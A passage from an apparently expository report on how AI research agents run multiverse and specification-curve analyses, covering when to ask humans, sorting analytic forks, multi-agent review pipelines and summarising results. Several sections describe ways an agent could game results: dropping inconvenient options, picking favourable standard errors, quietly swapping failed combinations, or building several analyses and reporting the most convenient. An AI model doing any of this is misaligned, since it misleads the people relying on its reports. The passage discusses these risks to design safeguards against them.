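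Somebody also has to take responsibility for the choice. If a hospital changes a treatment because of an analysis, patients and regulators can reasonably expect a person to explain why the analysis excluded certain cases. Running every option doesn't provide that person, and asking a human might do so only if the human understands the choice well enough to defend it. Someone who clicks "approve" on an unfamiliar term accepts responsibility without making much of a judgement.

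Zhu argues that agents should ask more questions of this kind but doesn't test whether doing so produces better analyses. Zhu also points out that sometimes nobody available knows the answer, and the agent may then have to keep both versions or claim less.

People can also supply some of this information before the agent needs it. One researcher in the Atlas interviews kept a file of research objectives and analytical preferences and told the agent to consult it at every review. An agent can answer many questions from a file like that without interrupting anyone, though the interviewees found that written plans still left many choices open.

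### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies want their models to ask when it matters and to avoid unnecessary questions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, as of June 2026, tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also warns Claude against assuming too much about what users "really" want. But it lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the behaviours that make Claude annoying and less useful.

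OpenAI's guidance (October 27, 2025 version) is more detailed. The model and the user should agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers the goals the model may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause. A good scope settles the most important uncertainties about what the user wants and avoids needless interactions later. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant sends a single message listing the dates, a budget limit and its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights.

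When a user's intention is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. The model should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would, so that it doesn't ask trivial questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents as filling in details on their own while keeping real-world side effects under control. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

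This advice broadly agrees with a value-of-information analysis, but it fits some kinds of work better than others. OpenAI asks for the most caution where a misunderstanding could cause irreversible harm, and its examples of side effects include deleting files, sending emails and spending money. An analytic choice is easier to undo, because the agent can rerun the analysis in minutes, but it can cause harm later if someone acts on the result without knowing that a reasonable alternative would have reversed it.

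For a research agent, the instruction to state assumptions may therefore matter more than the instructions about when to pause. But a list of assumptions can be long, and readers can't see from it which ones changed the result. An agent that has run the alternatives can report which ones did. If the alternatives all address the question the human meant to ask and lead to the same conclusion, the agent also has something close to the robust answer OpenAI asks for.

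## Sorting forks into those to run and those to settle first

When several analyses agree, the human learns something only if each was a fair attempt to answer their question. An agent therefore has to sort its forks before it runs anything. Some forks belong in the multiverse analysis, and for the others the agent should first settle on one option, either by itself or by asking the human.

### Equivalent, better and uncertain options

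The first guides to multiverse analysis told researchers to vary their arbitrary choices but gave little advice on how to recognise an arbitrary choice. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) tried to fill that gap in *A Guide to the Multiverse*. They ask whether there is reason, before seeing any results, to expect two options to give different answers.

One reason to settle a fork first is that its options measure the same thing with different accuracy. Suppose a researcher has four indicators of a trait that each correlate 0.60 with it. Their sum correlates 0.83 with the trait, so an analysis that uses only one indicator will tend to find a weaker relationship than one that uses the sum. A multiverse analysis of teenagers' well-being and digital technology use included more than 15,000 shortened versions of its well-being scales. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that a single item from one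 of those scales had a reliability (the share of its variation that is signal rather than noise) of 0.14, compared with about 0.80 for the full 25 items.

The options may also estimate different effects, as they often do when they use different control variables. A confounder influences both the cause and the outcome, so leaving it out biases the estimate. A mediator lies on the path between them, so controlling for it removes part of the effect. The analysis then estimates the direct effect, but the researcher may have wanted the total effect.

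Finally, the options may differ in precision. In a study of social class and generosity, different exclusion rules left samples ranging from 114 to 300 people. Estimates from the smallest samples would have varied more even if every rule had been equally sensible.

Del Giudice and Gangestad use these reasons to classify forks into three types, each with its own advice:

- Type E, for equivalence. The options measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. The researcher should run them all, in one multiverse analysis.
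- Type N, for nonequivalence. One option is better for estimating the effect of interest. The researcher should use that option, and anyone who still wants to see the other should run it as a separate analysis.
- Type U, for uncertainty. The researcher has no good grounds for expecting the options to be equivalent, or suspects that one is better without knowing which. For example, a questionnaire and a behavioural test might both measure a trait, with no evidence about which does it better. The researcher should run the options separately and treat the comparison as exploratory.

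Types E and U are easy to confuse because the researcher can't name the better option in either case. The choice shouldn't matter much in Type E, but it may matter a great deal in Type U.

Running a few forks that should have been settled first can fill the spread with worse analyses. If an analysis has five forks with two options each, and one option at each fork is better, only one of the 32 specifications (3%) uses the better option at every fork. With three options at each fork, only one in 243 (0.4%) does.

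### How mixing them hides an effect

Del Giudice and Gangestad use an invented study of whether inflammation causes depression to demonstrate the problem. They generated data for 300 people, so they knew the true effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in inflammation directly raised depression by 0.20 standard deviations. Inflammation also caused pain, which worsened depression, and age affected both inflammation and depression.

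Fatigue was a result of both inflammation and depression. Statisticians call such a variable a collider, and controlling for it distorts the estimated relationship between its causes. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, because something else must explain their fatigue. Controlling for fatigue therefore makes inflammation and depression look more negatively related than they are.

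Del Giudice and Gangestad first ran a multiverse analysis without sorting the forks. They combined 19 predictors built from four blood markers of inflammation, 16 sets of controls and four ways to handle outliers, which made 1,216 specifications. The estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.25, with a median of 0.01. Only 27% were significant, some positive and some negative. Most readers would have concluded that the effect was roughly zero or too fragile to trust.

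Then they sorted the forks:

- A combination of markers measures inflammation better than any single marker, so they used only combinations. The fourth marker looked weak because it barely correlated with the others. They calculated that, at worst, including it would lower the validity of the combination by about 0.06, so they treated the versions with and without it as equivalent.
- Laboratory errors were likely, so removing outliers was better than keeping them all. The three cut-offs left between 283 and 289 people, and no cut-off had a better justification than the others, so they kept all three.
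- They wanted the direct effect, so they controlled for age and pain. They left out a genotype that raises inflammation, because controlling for it could make the estimate less precise.
- They supposed that the researchers didn't know whether fatigue was a collider or a mediator, and ran separate analyses with and without it.

This left two sets of six specifications, about 1% of the original number. The six that excluded fatigue, which was the correct choice for these data, all gave significant estimates between 0.14 and 0.16. They were below 0.20 because the markers measured inflammation imperfectly. The six that included fatigue gave estimates from −0.04 to 0.01, none of them significant.

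Half of the original 1,216 specifications controlled for fatigue, and those tended to give negative estimates, while the rest tended to give positive ones. The median was near zero mostly because it combined the two groups. The simulation includes a strong collider by design, so we can't use it to estimate how often real analyses go wrong like this. But it shows that adding specifications can make a multiverse analysis less informative.

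### Two other sets of conditions

Simonsohn and colleagues include a specification in a specification curve only if it is theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant with the others. These conditions also help sort forks into those to run and those to settle first. For example, someone who has already transformed a variable *x* into log(*x* + 1) needn't also try log(*x* + 1.1), because it would be redundant.

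Simonsohn and colleagues applied these conditions to a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. Their choices show how much judgement this involves. They included a linear regression on the logarithm of deaths, despite earlier simulations that counted against this method, because the hurricane records might not match the data those simulations assumed. They left out a model designed for data with many zeros, since only 10% of the storms had caused no deaths. They also left out tropical storms and hurricanes outside the Atlantic, though they acknowledged that including them would be sensible, because the data in most papers can't be expanded so easily, which isn't one of the three conditions.

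A separate set of tests comes from clinical trials, where researchers use sensitivity analyses to check whether a result depends on the assumptions behind the main analysis. *Choosing sensitivity analyses for randomised trials* (Morris, Kahan and White, 2014) proposes three questions to ask about any sensitivity analysis.

One test is whether an alternative analysis addresses the same question as the main analysis. In one trial, researchers randomly chose which of 67,800 men to invite for a scan that detects aneurysms, and 20% of the invited men declined. The effect of an invitation is a different quantity from the effect of a scan on men who would accept one, so a gap between the two estimates is no reason to doubt either. Morris and colleagues would report the effect of the scan as a secondary analysis.

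One test is whether the alternative analysis could give a different answer. If a researcher fills in missing values with a model that makes the same assumptions as the original test, the result will barely change. Morris and colleagues compare this to being reassured by running one analysis twice. When it isn't obvious whether two analyses could disagree, they suggest trying to construct a dataset on which they do. A research agent could do this in minutes.

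A fork is worth running only if there would be real uncertainty about which answer to believe when the answers differ. If a trial randomised whole clinics, for example, an analysis that treated the patients as unrelated might contradict one that allowed for the grouping. Nobody would believe the analysis that ignored the grouping, so there is no point in running it. In *Many analyses*, a post on his blog under the name tpmorris, Morris phrases this test as uncertainty about which answer one would bet on. He also considers "not invalid or redundant" a very low bar, because analyses that meet it can still rest on much less plausible assumptions than others.

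The three approaches mostly agree about poor options but treat uncertain ones differently:

| Situation | Simonsohn and colleagues | Morris and colleagues | Del Giudice and Gangestad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options answer different questions | Exclude any that don't fit the theory | Report the other one as a secondary analysis | Run them separately |
| One option is clearly worse | Exclude it | Exclude it | Exclude it, or run it separately |
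| The options can't give different answers | Keep one | Keep one | No specific rule |
| Only one option is right, but nobody knows which | Keep both if both seem valid | Keep both | Run them separately |

The disagreement in the last row is smaller than it looks. A trial report normally has one main analysis and a few named checks, so readers can see which assumption produced which result. A multiverse analysis may pool hundreds of results into one median or range, which hides the assumptions behind them. Keeping both options is fine as long as nobody averages their results.

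The approaches also differ on precision. Morris and colleagues accept a check that is less powerful than the main analysis, but Del Giudice and Gangestad count a large loss of power as a reason not to group options together. An agent can reasonably run a less precise option, but it shouldn't treat a non-significant result from a much smaller sample as evidence that the effect is fragile.

Specifications can fit the same theory without sharing an estimand. In the hurricane analysis, for example, some specifications estimated the average effect of a feminine name, and others estimated how much that effect grew with the damage a storm caused. Sabine Hoffmann, who helped organise the workshop that tpmorris wrote about, suggested that we could still compare all the results that would lead to the same headline, even if their estimands differ. Morris found the idea interesting but unconvincing.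 Requiring a shared estimand seems the better default for an agent, because the person who commissioned the work may need the number as well as the headline.

### Four questions to ask about each fork

An agent should begin with options that a competent reviewer might accept on their own, as Short and colleagues recommend. But acceptable options may not be interchangeable. In a memory test, for example, researchers may score people by the share of answers they get right or by *d*′, which corrects for a tendency to say "yes". Both scores are standard, but they measure different things.

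For each fork, the agent should then ask the following questions in order:

1. Does the option change the estimand? If so, the agent should use the version that matches the request. If the request fits more than one version, it should ask.
2. Is one option wrong on known grounds? If so, the agent should drop it and record why. Good grounds include the study design, a known flaw in a method, or evidence that one measure is better than another.
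3. Does the choice depend on facts or aims that only the human has? If so, the agent should ask.
4. Is the remaining choice arbitrary? If so, the agent should run every option that could give a different answer. If one option must be right but nobody knows which, it should run the options as separate sets.

The estimand comes first because whether an option is right depends on what the analysis is meant to estimate. In the inflammation example, controlling for pain was correct because Del Giudice and Gangestad wanted the direct effect, but it would have been a mistake if they had wanted the total effect.

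The agent may use the data to answer the second question, but not the estimate of interest. Del Giudice and Gangestad judged the weak blood marker by its correlations with the other markers and with the genotype, without checking how well it predicted depression. If an agent dropped markers because they gave small effects, it would be choosing its result. For the same reason, it shouldn't call two options equivalent just because they produced similar estimates.

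These questions lead to one of three verdicts. The agent can run the options, fix one of them, or ask. A verdict of "ask" needn't stop the work, since the agent can run each version separately while it waits. The table gives a default verdict for eight common forks:

| Fork | Verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for outliers | Run | Often no cut-off has a better justification than the others | If someone may know whether the extreme cases are errors, ask |
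| Assumptions about missing data | Run, as separate sets | The observed data can't show which assumption is true | If someone may know why the values are missing, ask |
| Control measured after the treatment | Ask | Including it may change a total effect into a direct one | If the request clearly means the total effect, leave the control out |
| Level at which to cluster standard errors | Fix | It should follow from the study design | If the design leaves two levels defensible, run both |
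| Definition of the outcome | Ask | A different outcome can mean a different question | If the options measure one outcome about equally well, run them |
| Outcome in logs or original units | Fix | One gives a percentage change and the other an amount, and the request often implies which | If the agent can convert both to the same quantity, run both |
| Population | Ask | The human knows whom the answer should cover | If the request names the population, fix it |
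| Significance threshold | Fix | It changes the label on a result but not the estimate | If the human's decision needs a stricter standard, use that |

Before it sees any estimate, the agent should fix in writing its designated inference, which is its method for computing standard errors and p-values, including the clustering level and the significance threshold. Otherwise, it could make a result significant by changing these choices, without changing the estimate.

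Sometimes the best method is known but impractical. Morris and colleagues describe a trial that randomised ambulances to carry a device for chest compressions. Crews moved between ambulances, and crews and ambulances both moved between sites, so patients were grouped in three overlapping ways. The planned analysis accounted only for grouping by ambulance, because a model with all three groupings might have needed new statistical methods and software. In such cases, an agent should settle on the best method it can run and say what that method leaves out.

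Missing data need particular care because much depends on what the agent assumes. Morris and colleagues give the example of a planned trial of a Chinese exercise routine, with 222 students and muscle strength as the outcome. A standard analysis might fill in the missing scores by assuming those students were as strong as comparable students who took the test. But weaker students may be more likely to skip it. To allow for this, the researcher can subtract one unit from every filled-in score and repeat the analysis. Other versions could subtract more, change only one group's scores, or add a unit.

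The agent can't choose between such assumptions by checking which fits best. According to the National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010), different models of why data are missing can fit the observed data equally well and still lead to different conclusions. Someone on the trial staff who remembers why students missed the test could help more than any further computation.

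An agent can run some alternative outcome definitions, but others need to be settled first. In a trial for people with chronic pain, the planners worried that some participants would misread two questions and give a high score where they meant a low one, so they planned a second analysis that reverses the suspicious answers. Both versions are meant to measure the same thing, so the agent can run both. Replacing pain-related disability with the number of days off work would answer a different question, so that choice should be settled first.

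### When only one set of controls can be right

Causal uncertainty is harder to deal with. In the inflammation example, the researchers had to decide whether to control for fatigue without knowing whether it was a collider or a mediator. To estimate the direct effect, they should control for it if it is a mediator but not if it is a collider. One of those choices is wrong, so the fork isn't arbitrary. The football teams faced a similar problem when they argued over whether to control for a player's club and league.

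Before running anything, the agent should check whether the uncertainty matters for the estimand the human wants. Suppose the human wants the total effect of inflammation on depression, including any part that passes through pain or fatigue. Fatigue then stays out of the model whether it is a collider or a mediator. An agent that asks whether the human wants the total or direct effect may therefore never need to ask how fatigue works, and the human is more likely to know which effect they want.

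If the human does want the direct effect, the agent can't use the data to choose between the two models of fatigue, because both predict the same pattern of correlations. In other cases the data may help, since causal models often predict different correlations once certain variables are held constant. A free tool called DAGitty lists those predictions so that researchers can test them.

The human might still know something that settles the question. For example, if the study measured fatigue a year before anyone became depressed, fatigue is unlikely to be a result of depression. But if the human doesn't know, the agent shouldn't press them to choose. Their guess would reduce two possible answers to one and give that answer a human's approval.

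If the question stays open, the agent should run the two sets separately, as Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend, and report that the estimate is about 0.15 if fatigue is a collider and about zero if it is a mediator. Pooling the twelve specifications would give a median of roughly 0.08, which is wrong under both models. Separate results also make clear that further research would have to establish which role fatigue plays.

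This gets unwieldy when many controls are uncertain. Del Giudice and Gangestad discuss a study of mortality that tried all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations of 13 controls, including diabetes, heart disease and physical activity. That is too many to report one by one, but most of the combinations probably don't correspond to a causal story that anyone believes. It would be better for the agent to write down the few plausible stories first, work out which controls each requires, and create one set of specifications per story.

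Short and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the choice of controls belongs in a multiverse analysis. Some treat it like any other choice, especially in observational studies where confounding is the main worry. That may be reasonable for learning how much published results could vary because researchers use different controls, but it is much less helpful for learning how inflammation affects depression.

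### The sorting is also a judgement

One objection is that the agent decides which forks are arbitrary, so it could make its silent choices earlier. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman raise a similar concern about human researchers. They accept that the three types may make sense in theory but argue that applying them depends heavily on a researcher's knowledge of the field and of statistics. They expect uncertain forks to be common and point out that separate analyses make more work for authors and readers. At worst, researchers could call options equivalent when that supports their preferred result. Even honest researchers may end up with different multiverses.

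This happened in research on teenagers and technology. Rohrer and colleagues describe how one team ran a specification curve on three datasets and concluded that any association between technology use and well-being was small. Critics who doubted some of the team's choices ran their own curve on the same datasets and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Running many specifications didn't settle which ones belonged in the analysis.

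Agents are vulnerable to the same problem. The Opus agents that all measured market efficiency with variance ratios might well drop autocorrelation as an inferior measure on "known grounds", or never list it. An agent with a preferred conclusion could also guess which options would weaken it and find reasons to exclude them.

Refusing to sort doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which options go on the list. In the inflammation example, the unsorted analysis also missed a real effect. Del Giudice and Gangestad reply that their framework makes researchers justify each classification with evidence or theory, so that readers can challenge it. Anyone who knows the field can read a sentence explaining why the agent left out fatigue and object if it's wrong, which is easier than criticising 1,216 specifications. A second agent can check the reasons too, although it may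 share the first one's habits.

An agent should also sort its forks before it has any estimates, so that it can't react to them. Miao and colleagues' agents diverged only once they began reacting to their own estimates. Sorting early reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an agent could still act on a guess about what each option will show.

When the agent isn't sure how to classify a fork, it should treat the fork as uncertain rather than equivalent. If the options turn out to be equivalent, the report will be slightly longer than necessary, whereas wrongly treating them as equivalent could hide the correct answer in a pooled result. Short and colleagues report that some researchers would replace the three types with a continuous scale of equivalence. An agent can allow for this by recording how confident it is in each classification.

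The agent can also test whether a disputed exclusion matters by running the excluded options as a separate set. If the conclusion is the same, there is little reason to argue about the exclusion. If it changes, the answer depends on the agent's reason for leaving those options out, so the agent should show the human that reason alongside both results.

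## Building the set of analyses

Once an agent has sorted its forks, it has to turn them into a set of specifications and run them. An agent that does this alone can drop an inconvenient option, choose whichever standard errors make the result look clearest, or make a coding error that nobody notices. To prevent these problems, Gao and Xiao designed a pipeline they call agentic multiverse analysis, in which several agents divide the work and none checks its own. They tested it on ten published studies from one management journal and labeled the studies Papers A to J to protect the original authors.

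### How the pipeline works

One agent first reads a paper's data and code and drafts a configuration file containing the research question, the published conclusion and the exact estimates to reproduce. A human reviews the file before the other agents start, so they can't change the claim under test once they know which claims hold up.

A reproduction agent then writes its own code for the headline estimate, working from the original code as well as the paper's description. The run continues only if every coefficient comes within 15% of its target. Nearly all of them matched to within rounding, though Gao and Xiao had picked only papers whose files made this possible. If an agent can't reproduce the original answer with the original method, a different answer under another method might only mean that the agent misread a file.

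New data has no published estimate to reproduce, so two agents could instead build the dataset separately and compare the results, or check the dataset against known totals.

Next, an agent lists the forks. Its instructions are to include every plausible option, even those it suspects are wrong, without judging them. The list must cover at least eleven kinds of choice, such as the outcome, the sample, the control variables and the time window. For each option, the agent has to name the file, column or formula that would implement it, so it can't pad the list with analyses that the data don't support. The agent produced 138 to 266 options per paper, at 10 to 28 forks.

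A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid and gives a reason, using a rubric based on Simonsohn and colleagues' three conditions. An agent that both listed and judged the options might leave out an unusual one to avoid defending it, or judge its own suggestions too leniently. The validating agent must also judge the original authors' choices as strictly as any others. In three of the ten papers, it rated the authors' headline choice invalid.

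This separation doesn't help with options missing from the list. The listing and validating agents both ran on Claude Opus 5, so they probably overlook many of the same options, and the validating agent's job was to rate the list rather than extend it.

The validating agent also chooses the grid, which is the set of combinations to run, and the designated inference. A script then checks that every option has a rating, that the grid is within the size limits and that the inference method is written down. No alternative estimate exists yet, so the agent can't choose a method for its low p-value.

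The agent can still choose a method that other experts would reject. Gao and Xiao compared the inference methods that three models chose for four papers. They picked three of the papers because two of the models had already disagreed about them. All three models agreed on the fourth, which had a textbook answer. On two of the others, the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, declined to approve any method for the headline p-value.

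An implementation agent then writes a script that runs exactly the approved grid. If a combination can't run, the script must record the failure and the reason. Without this rule, the agent might quietly run a similar combination instead, and the label in the report would no longer match the analysis.

A review agent that didn't write the script compares it with the approved list and the raw data. It can't edit the code, so the implementation agent has to fix each serious error or rebut the finding in writing. Across the ten papers, the reviewers recorded five errors that made results untrustworthy and 41 other major ones. Two of the errors show why this step needs a separate agent:

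- One agent labelled an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test. A real randomisation test reassigns the treatment in ways that the study could have assigned it, and counts how often the estimate is as extreme as the real one. Shuffling individual patients when the study assigned whole clinics, for example, would give a p-value that looks normal but means little.
- Another agent built a placebo test that the true effect contaminated. A placebo test looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one, such as before a policy began. If some of the data come from after the policy began, the test can't show what the estimates look like without an effect.

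Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the review agents caught them before any human reviewed the work. The agents also recalculated three randomly chosen estimates per paper, but this is a weak check by itself. If 10% of the estimates in a grid were wrong, three random draws would include a wrong one only 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), so reading the code is probably the more useful part of the review.

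Finally, one agent looks up what the original authors said about the forks that mattered most, and another writes the report. A script must generate every number in the report, so the agent can't misremember or invent a result.

### What the grid leaves untested

The ten lists contained 1,857 options, of which the validating agents rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. The grids produced 1,755 estimates. Each paper cost between $28 and $96 in model use and took 2.0 to 4.9 hours of agent time.

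For each paper, the pipeline crossed the valid options at only four to eight forks and held the rest at a default. It also ran a limited number of questionable options outside the main grid. Some such restriction is hard to avoid, because an analysis with 20 forks and three valid options at each has 3²⁰ specifications, or about 3.5 billion. Crossing only five of those forks gives 243.

In this example, the agent never tries the alternatives at the other 15 forks. If one of those forks would reverse the conclusion, the report won't show it, and a reader who sees 243 estimates may assume the agent tried everything important. The validating agent picks the forks it expects to matter most, but it has to pick them before seeing any estimates, so it is partly guessing.

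An agent can check the remaining forks by changing them one at a time. With 15 forks and two alternatives to the default at each, this adds only 30 specifications. It reveals any fork that changes the conclusion when the others are at their defaults. But it misses forks that change the conclusion only in combination, as an outlier rule and a weighting scheme might.

To look for combinations, the agent could also run a random sample of the 3.5 billion specifications, after excluding pairings that make no sense. In a sample of 500, any two options from different forks would appear together about 56 times (500 ÷ 9). The agent could also use the sample to estimate the share of all specifications that support the conclusion, to within about four percentage points. This would use computing time better than adding a sixth fork to the grid, which would increase the specifications from 243 to 729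 and still leave 14 forks untested.

### Listing options or sampling analyses

A researcher can have many agents analyse the data independently, log everything they try and take the options from the logs, instead of asking one agent for a list. Miao and colleagues did this for the question about immigration and the welfare state. They ran 60 agents, of which 20 favoured immigration, 20 opposed it and 20 had no stated view. The agents fitted about 6,000 specifications in total, and 4,392 remained after a check for unusable estimates and a review for major errors. The 60 runs cost about $100.

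Gao and Xiao preferred a list because the agents in their pilot spent much of their effort rediscovering the same forks. Their pipeline needs eight agent sessions per paper, compared with 450 runs in the pilot. A list also lets researchers combine options systematically. In a sample, agents that choose one measure may also tend to choose a particular model, which makes it hard to tell which choice changed the estimate.

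But an agent that only lists options can miss choices that arise while someone is writing the code. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) found 317 forks in the code of 223 analyses of the football data. Most of the forks came up in only a few analyses. One was what to do with player–referee pairs that had no skin-tone rating. An agent planning the analysis might not think of that until it finds the missing ratings.

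The data can also restrict the list. If somebody removed certain records before the agent received the file, the agent can't include analyses that keep them. For one of the ten papers, Gao and Xiao rebuilt the outcome from public source records, which allowed choices about the sample that the processed file had ruled out.

Sampling is better at finding choices that arise during the work, but it often misses rare ones. If an agent has a 1% chance of using an option in any run, 60 runs have a 45% chance of finding it (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). If the model never uses an option, more runs won't find it. All 150 agents in the pilot fitted a trend line, and another 150 would probably have done the same.

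The instructions also affect what a sample contains. Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, including the outcome, the countries and the controls, so their method also relied partly on a list. Of the specifications that human teams had reported, 80% used a type of model that the agents had also used. This is encouraging, but it is a rough measure of coverage because two analyses can share a type of model and differ in everything else.

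Giving the agents opposing beliefs seems to have broadened the search. Specifications that measured immigration by the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative results, while those that measured the number arriving tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were about twice as high for the agents that favoured immigration as for those that opposed it. A biased agent is untrustworthy on its own, but agents with opposing biases can help to find options, as long as somebody collects all the options and a neutral procedure decides which to run.

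Listing and sampling also work well together. A few agents with different views could each attempt the analysis on shuffled data, so that they face the practical choices without learning the answer. The main agent could then add the options from their logs to its own list, have a separate agent validate them all, and run the grid with a script.

### How much a list can miss

The main weakness of either approach is that it may miss some analyses. Validation, scripted runs and code review all help handle options that someone has already thought of, but none is designed to reveal a missing one. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots from their training data, and that nobody knows how much the analyses they explore overlap with those humans would choose.

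Gao and Xiao tested how much the results depend on the model by having OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the whole pipeline on all ten papers, without access to the first run's work. For each fork that the first run had crossed, they matched the options by hand to those on the new lists. The two runs gave the same rating to 221 of 334 matched options, or 66%. Most disagreements were mild, and only 17 options were rated valid in one run and invalid in the other.

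The runs agreed on 74% of the options about estimation, such as the type of model and the time window. They agreed on only 60% of the options about what to measure and on whom, including the outcome, the sample and the controls. So the models differed more over the choices that can change the question, which are also the ones where a human is most likely to have a view.

These percentages leave out every option that only one model listed, so they don't measure coverage directly. Counting those options as disagreements would lower the percentages.

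Six of the ten overall verdicts matched, and three of the other four differed because of the choice of inference method. The fourth, for Paper I, differed because an option was missing. Paper I estimated the effect of a change that different groups adopted at different times. In the first run, the agents found that the adopting and comparison groups had been moving apart before the change, by nearly as much as the published effect. If a model ignores this, its estimate of the effect could include a trend that was already under way.

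The first run therefore controlled for the difference in trends in every specification. The published conclusion held in 10% of them, where the estimate was significant and had the same sign as the published one. GPT-5.6 Sol never listed that control, and the conclusion held in 46% of its specifications. The two runs also calculated standard errors differently, so the missing control may not explain the whole gap.

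Someone who read only the second report would have thought the conclusion much less fragile, and would have found no warning in the report. The first report's grid couldn't show how much the conclusion depended on the trend control, because every specification included it. The trend control was probably the most important choice in the analysis, but neither grid varied it.

In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out a fork made the conclusion look more robust. They point out that an omission could also make it look less robust, if the missing option supports the conclusion. An agent therefore can't correct for poor coverage by assuming the true spread is somewhat wider than the one it found.

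The agent can roughly estimate how many options are missing by comparing two independent lists. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by checking how many animals from one catch turn up in the next. Suppose one model lists 30 valid options, another lists 28, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 28 ÷ 20 = 42. The two lists contain 38 different options, so about four are missing. This calculation assumes that the lists are independent. Lists from models with similar tendencies overlap more than independent lists would, so the real number of missing options is probably higher.

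### Ways to find more options

Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models, which would have put the trend control on the list for Paper I. The models should work separately, because the pilot agents copied one another's methods once they saw the top-rated reports. The agent can merge the lists and send the result to the validating agent without identifying which model produced each proposal. This takes little compute compared with the rest of the pipeline, since the extra models only write lists.

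Earlier studies can supply options that no model suggests. For example, none of the pilot agents used relative changes from one period to the next, but an agent that had read how finance researchers usually measure trends could have added them. An agent should take the methods from earlier studies without looking at what those methods found in the same data, because it might otherwise favour options it knows will give a particular answer.

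People can add options too, but an open-ended request may not be enough. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) showed 48 people data analyses by an AI agent and asked what they would try next. The participants rarely suggested a specific alternative and tended to stick to the choices they had just seen. An agent that shows someone its list and asks whether anything is missing should therefore expect few additions. It would probably do better to ask specific questions before showing the list, such as "How do your colleagues usually measure this outcome?" or "Which records would you distrust?" The study didn't test this approach, but asking first would at least prevent the agent's choices from influencing the answer.

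Finally, the agent should keep a log of everything it tried or dropped, including the options it rejected and why, the combinations that failed to run, and any results it replaced after fixing an error. Readers can then tell an option the agent rejected from one it never considered, and they can ask for a rejected option if they disagree with the reason. The software should write the log automatically, because an agent that can edit the log can also leave things out.

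A log also guards against a newer form of cherry-picking. An agent that can build a multiverse analysis for tens of dollars can build five and report only the most convenient one, but all five would appear in the log.

*Code availability is not enough* (2026) proposes a file format that would suit part of this log. For each step of an analysis, the file lists the alternative decisions and the reason for each in ordinary language. It can also specify that every combination becomes a separate analysis, and a language model can then write the code. A person who can't program could read the file and add a line.

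### Fixing the set before seeing the results

The log shows whether an agent shaped its set of analyses to suit a result, but only afterwards. To keep results from influencing the set, the agent has to settle it before any estimate exists. Gao and Xiao's pipeline mostly does this, but its implementation agent runs the whole grid and prints the share of significant results before the code review. That agent and the reviewer can therefore see the results while they are still deciding what counts as an error.

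One paper studied a policy that began on a single date and tested its whole set of estimates against estimates for fake start dates. The reviewer found that many of the fake dates were too close to the real one, and moving them further away changed the p-value from 0.09 to 0.035. The correction was reasonable, because the real date fell inside most of the nearby comparison periods. But readers can't know whether the reviewer would have looked as hard for a problem if the first result had been significant.

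Some pipelines are stricter in other ways. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), for example, agents that rebuild or review the data may not estimate any treatment effect, and no agent may read another researcher's critique or reanalysis of the paper under study.

An agent with new data could combine these precautions by working in this order:

1. The human states the question and answers any that only they can answer. The agent writes down the estimand.
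2. Agents prepare and check the data without estimating the effect of interest.
3. Several models list options separately, and the agent adds options from earlier studies and from the human.
4. A separate agent rates every option, chooses which forks to cross, sets defaults for the others and designates the inference method.
5. Software saves all of this in a dated file that no agent can edit.
6. One agent writes the script and another reviews it, using a copy of the data in which the treatment has random values.
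7. The script runs every specification on the real data and saves every estimate and failure.
8. Another script generates the numbers for the report.

The random values in step 6 let the reviewer run the code and see its output without learning anything about the real answer. They also test the inference method. If the agent repeats the shuffle many times, each specification should give a significant result about 5% of the time. A much higher rate means the standard errors are too small or the code has a fault. For this test to work, the shuffle has to follow the study design. If a trial assigned whole clinics, for example, the agent has to shuffle whole clinics.

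If someone finds an error in the code after step 7, the agent should fix it, rerun every specification it could have affected and keep the old results in the log. If someone thinks of a good option that was missing, the agent should add it, label it as late and report the conclusion with and without it. The agent should remove an option at this stage only if it can point to an error that would have disqualified the option regardless of the estimate.

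## Summarising the spread of results

A multiverse analysis can produce hundreds of estimates, and few people will read them all, so the agent has to reduce them to a plot and a few numbers. Every common summary leaves something out, and a poor one can hide the analytic choice that matters most.

### Reading a specification curve

In a specification curve, the top panel shows the ordered estimates as dots, usually with their confidence intervals. The bottom panel has one row per option, with a mark below each dot whose specification used that option.

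The plot is easiest to read starting from the top panel, which shows where the dots cross zero and how many intervals exclude it. A smooth slope suggests that many choices each move the result a little, while a sudden jump suggests that one choice splits the results into groups, and the bottom panel can show which choice it is. If an option's marks bunch at one end of its row, the option goes with low or high estimates. If they spread evenly, it probably makes little difference.

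Simonsohn and colleagues plotted a curve from 1,728 specifications for the claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 additional deaths for a feminine name. Nearly all of them (1,704) had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant. The bottom panel showed that a negative estimate required an unusual combination of options, including a linear regression, the logarithm of the storm's damage and no control for the year.

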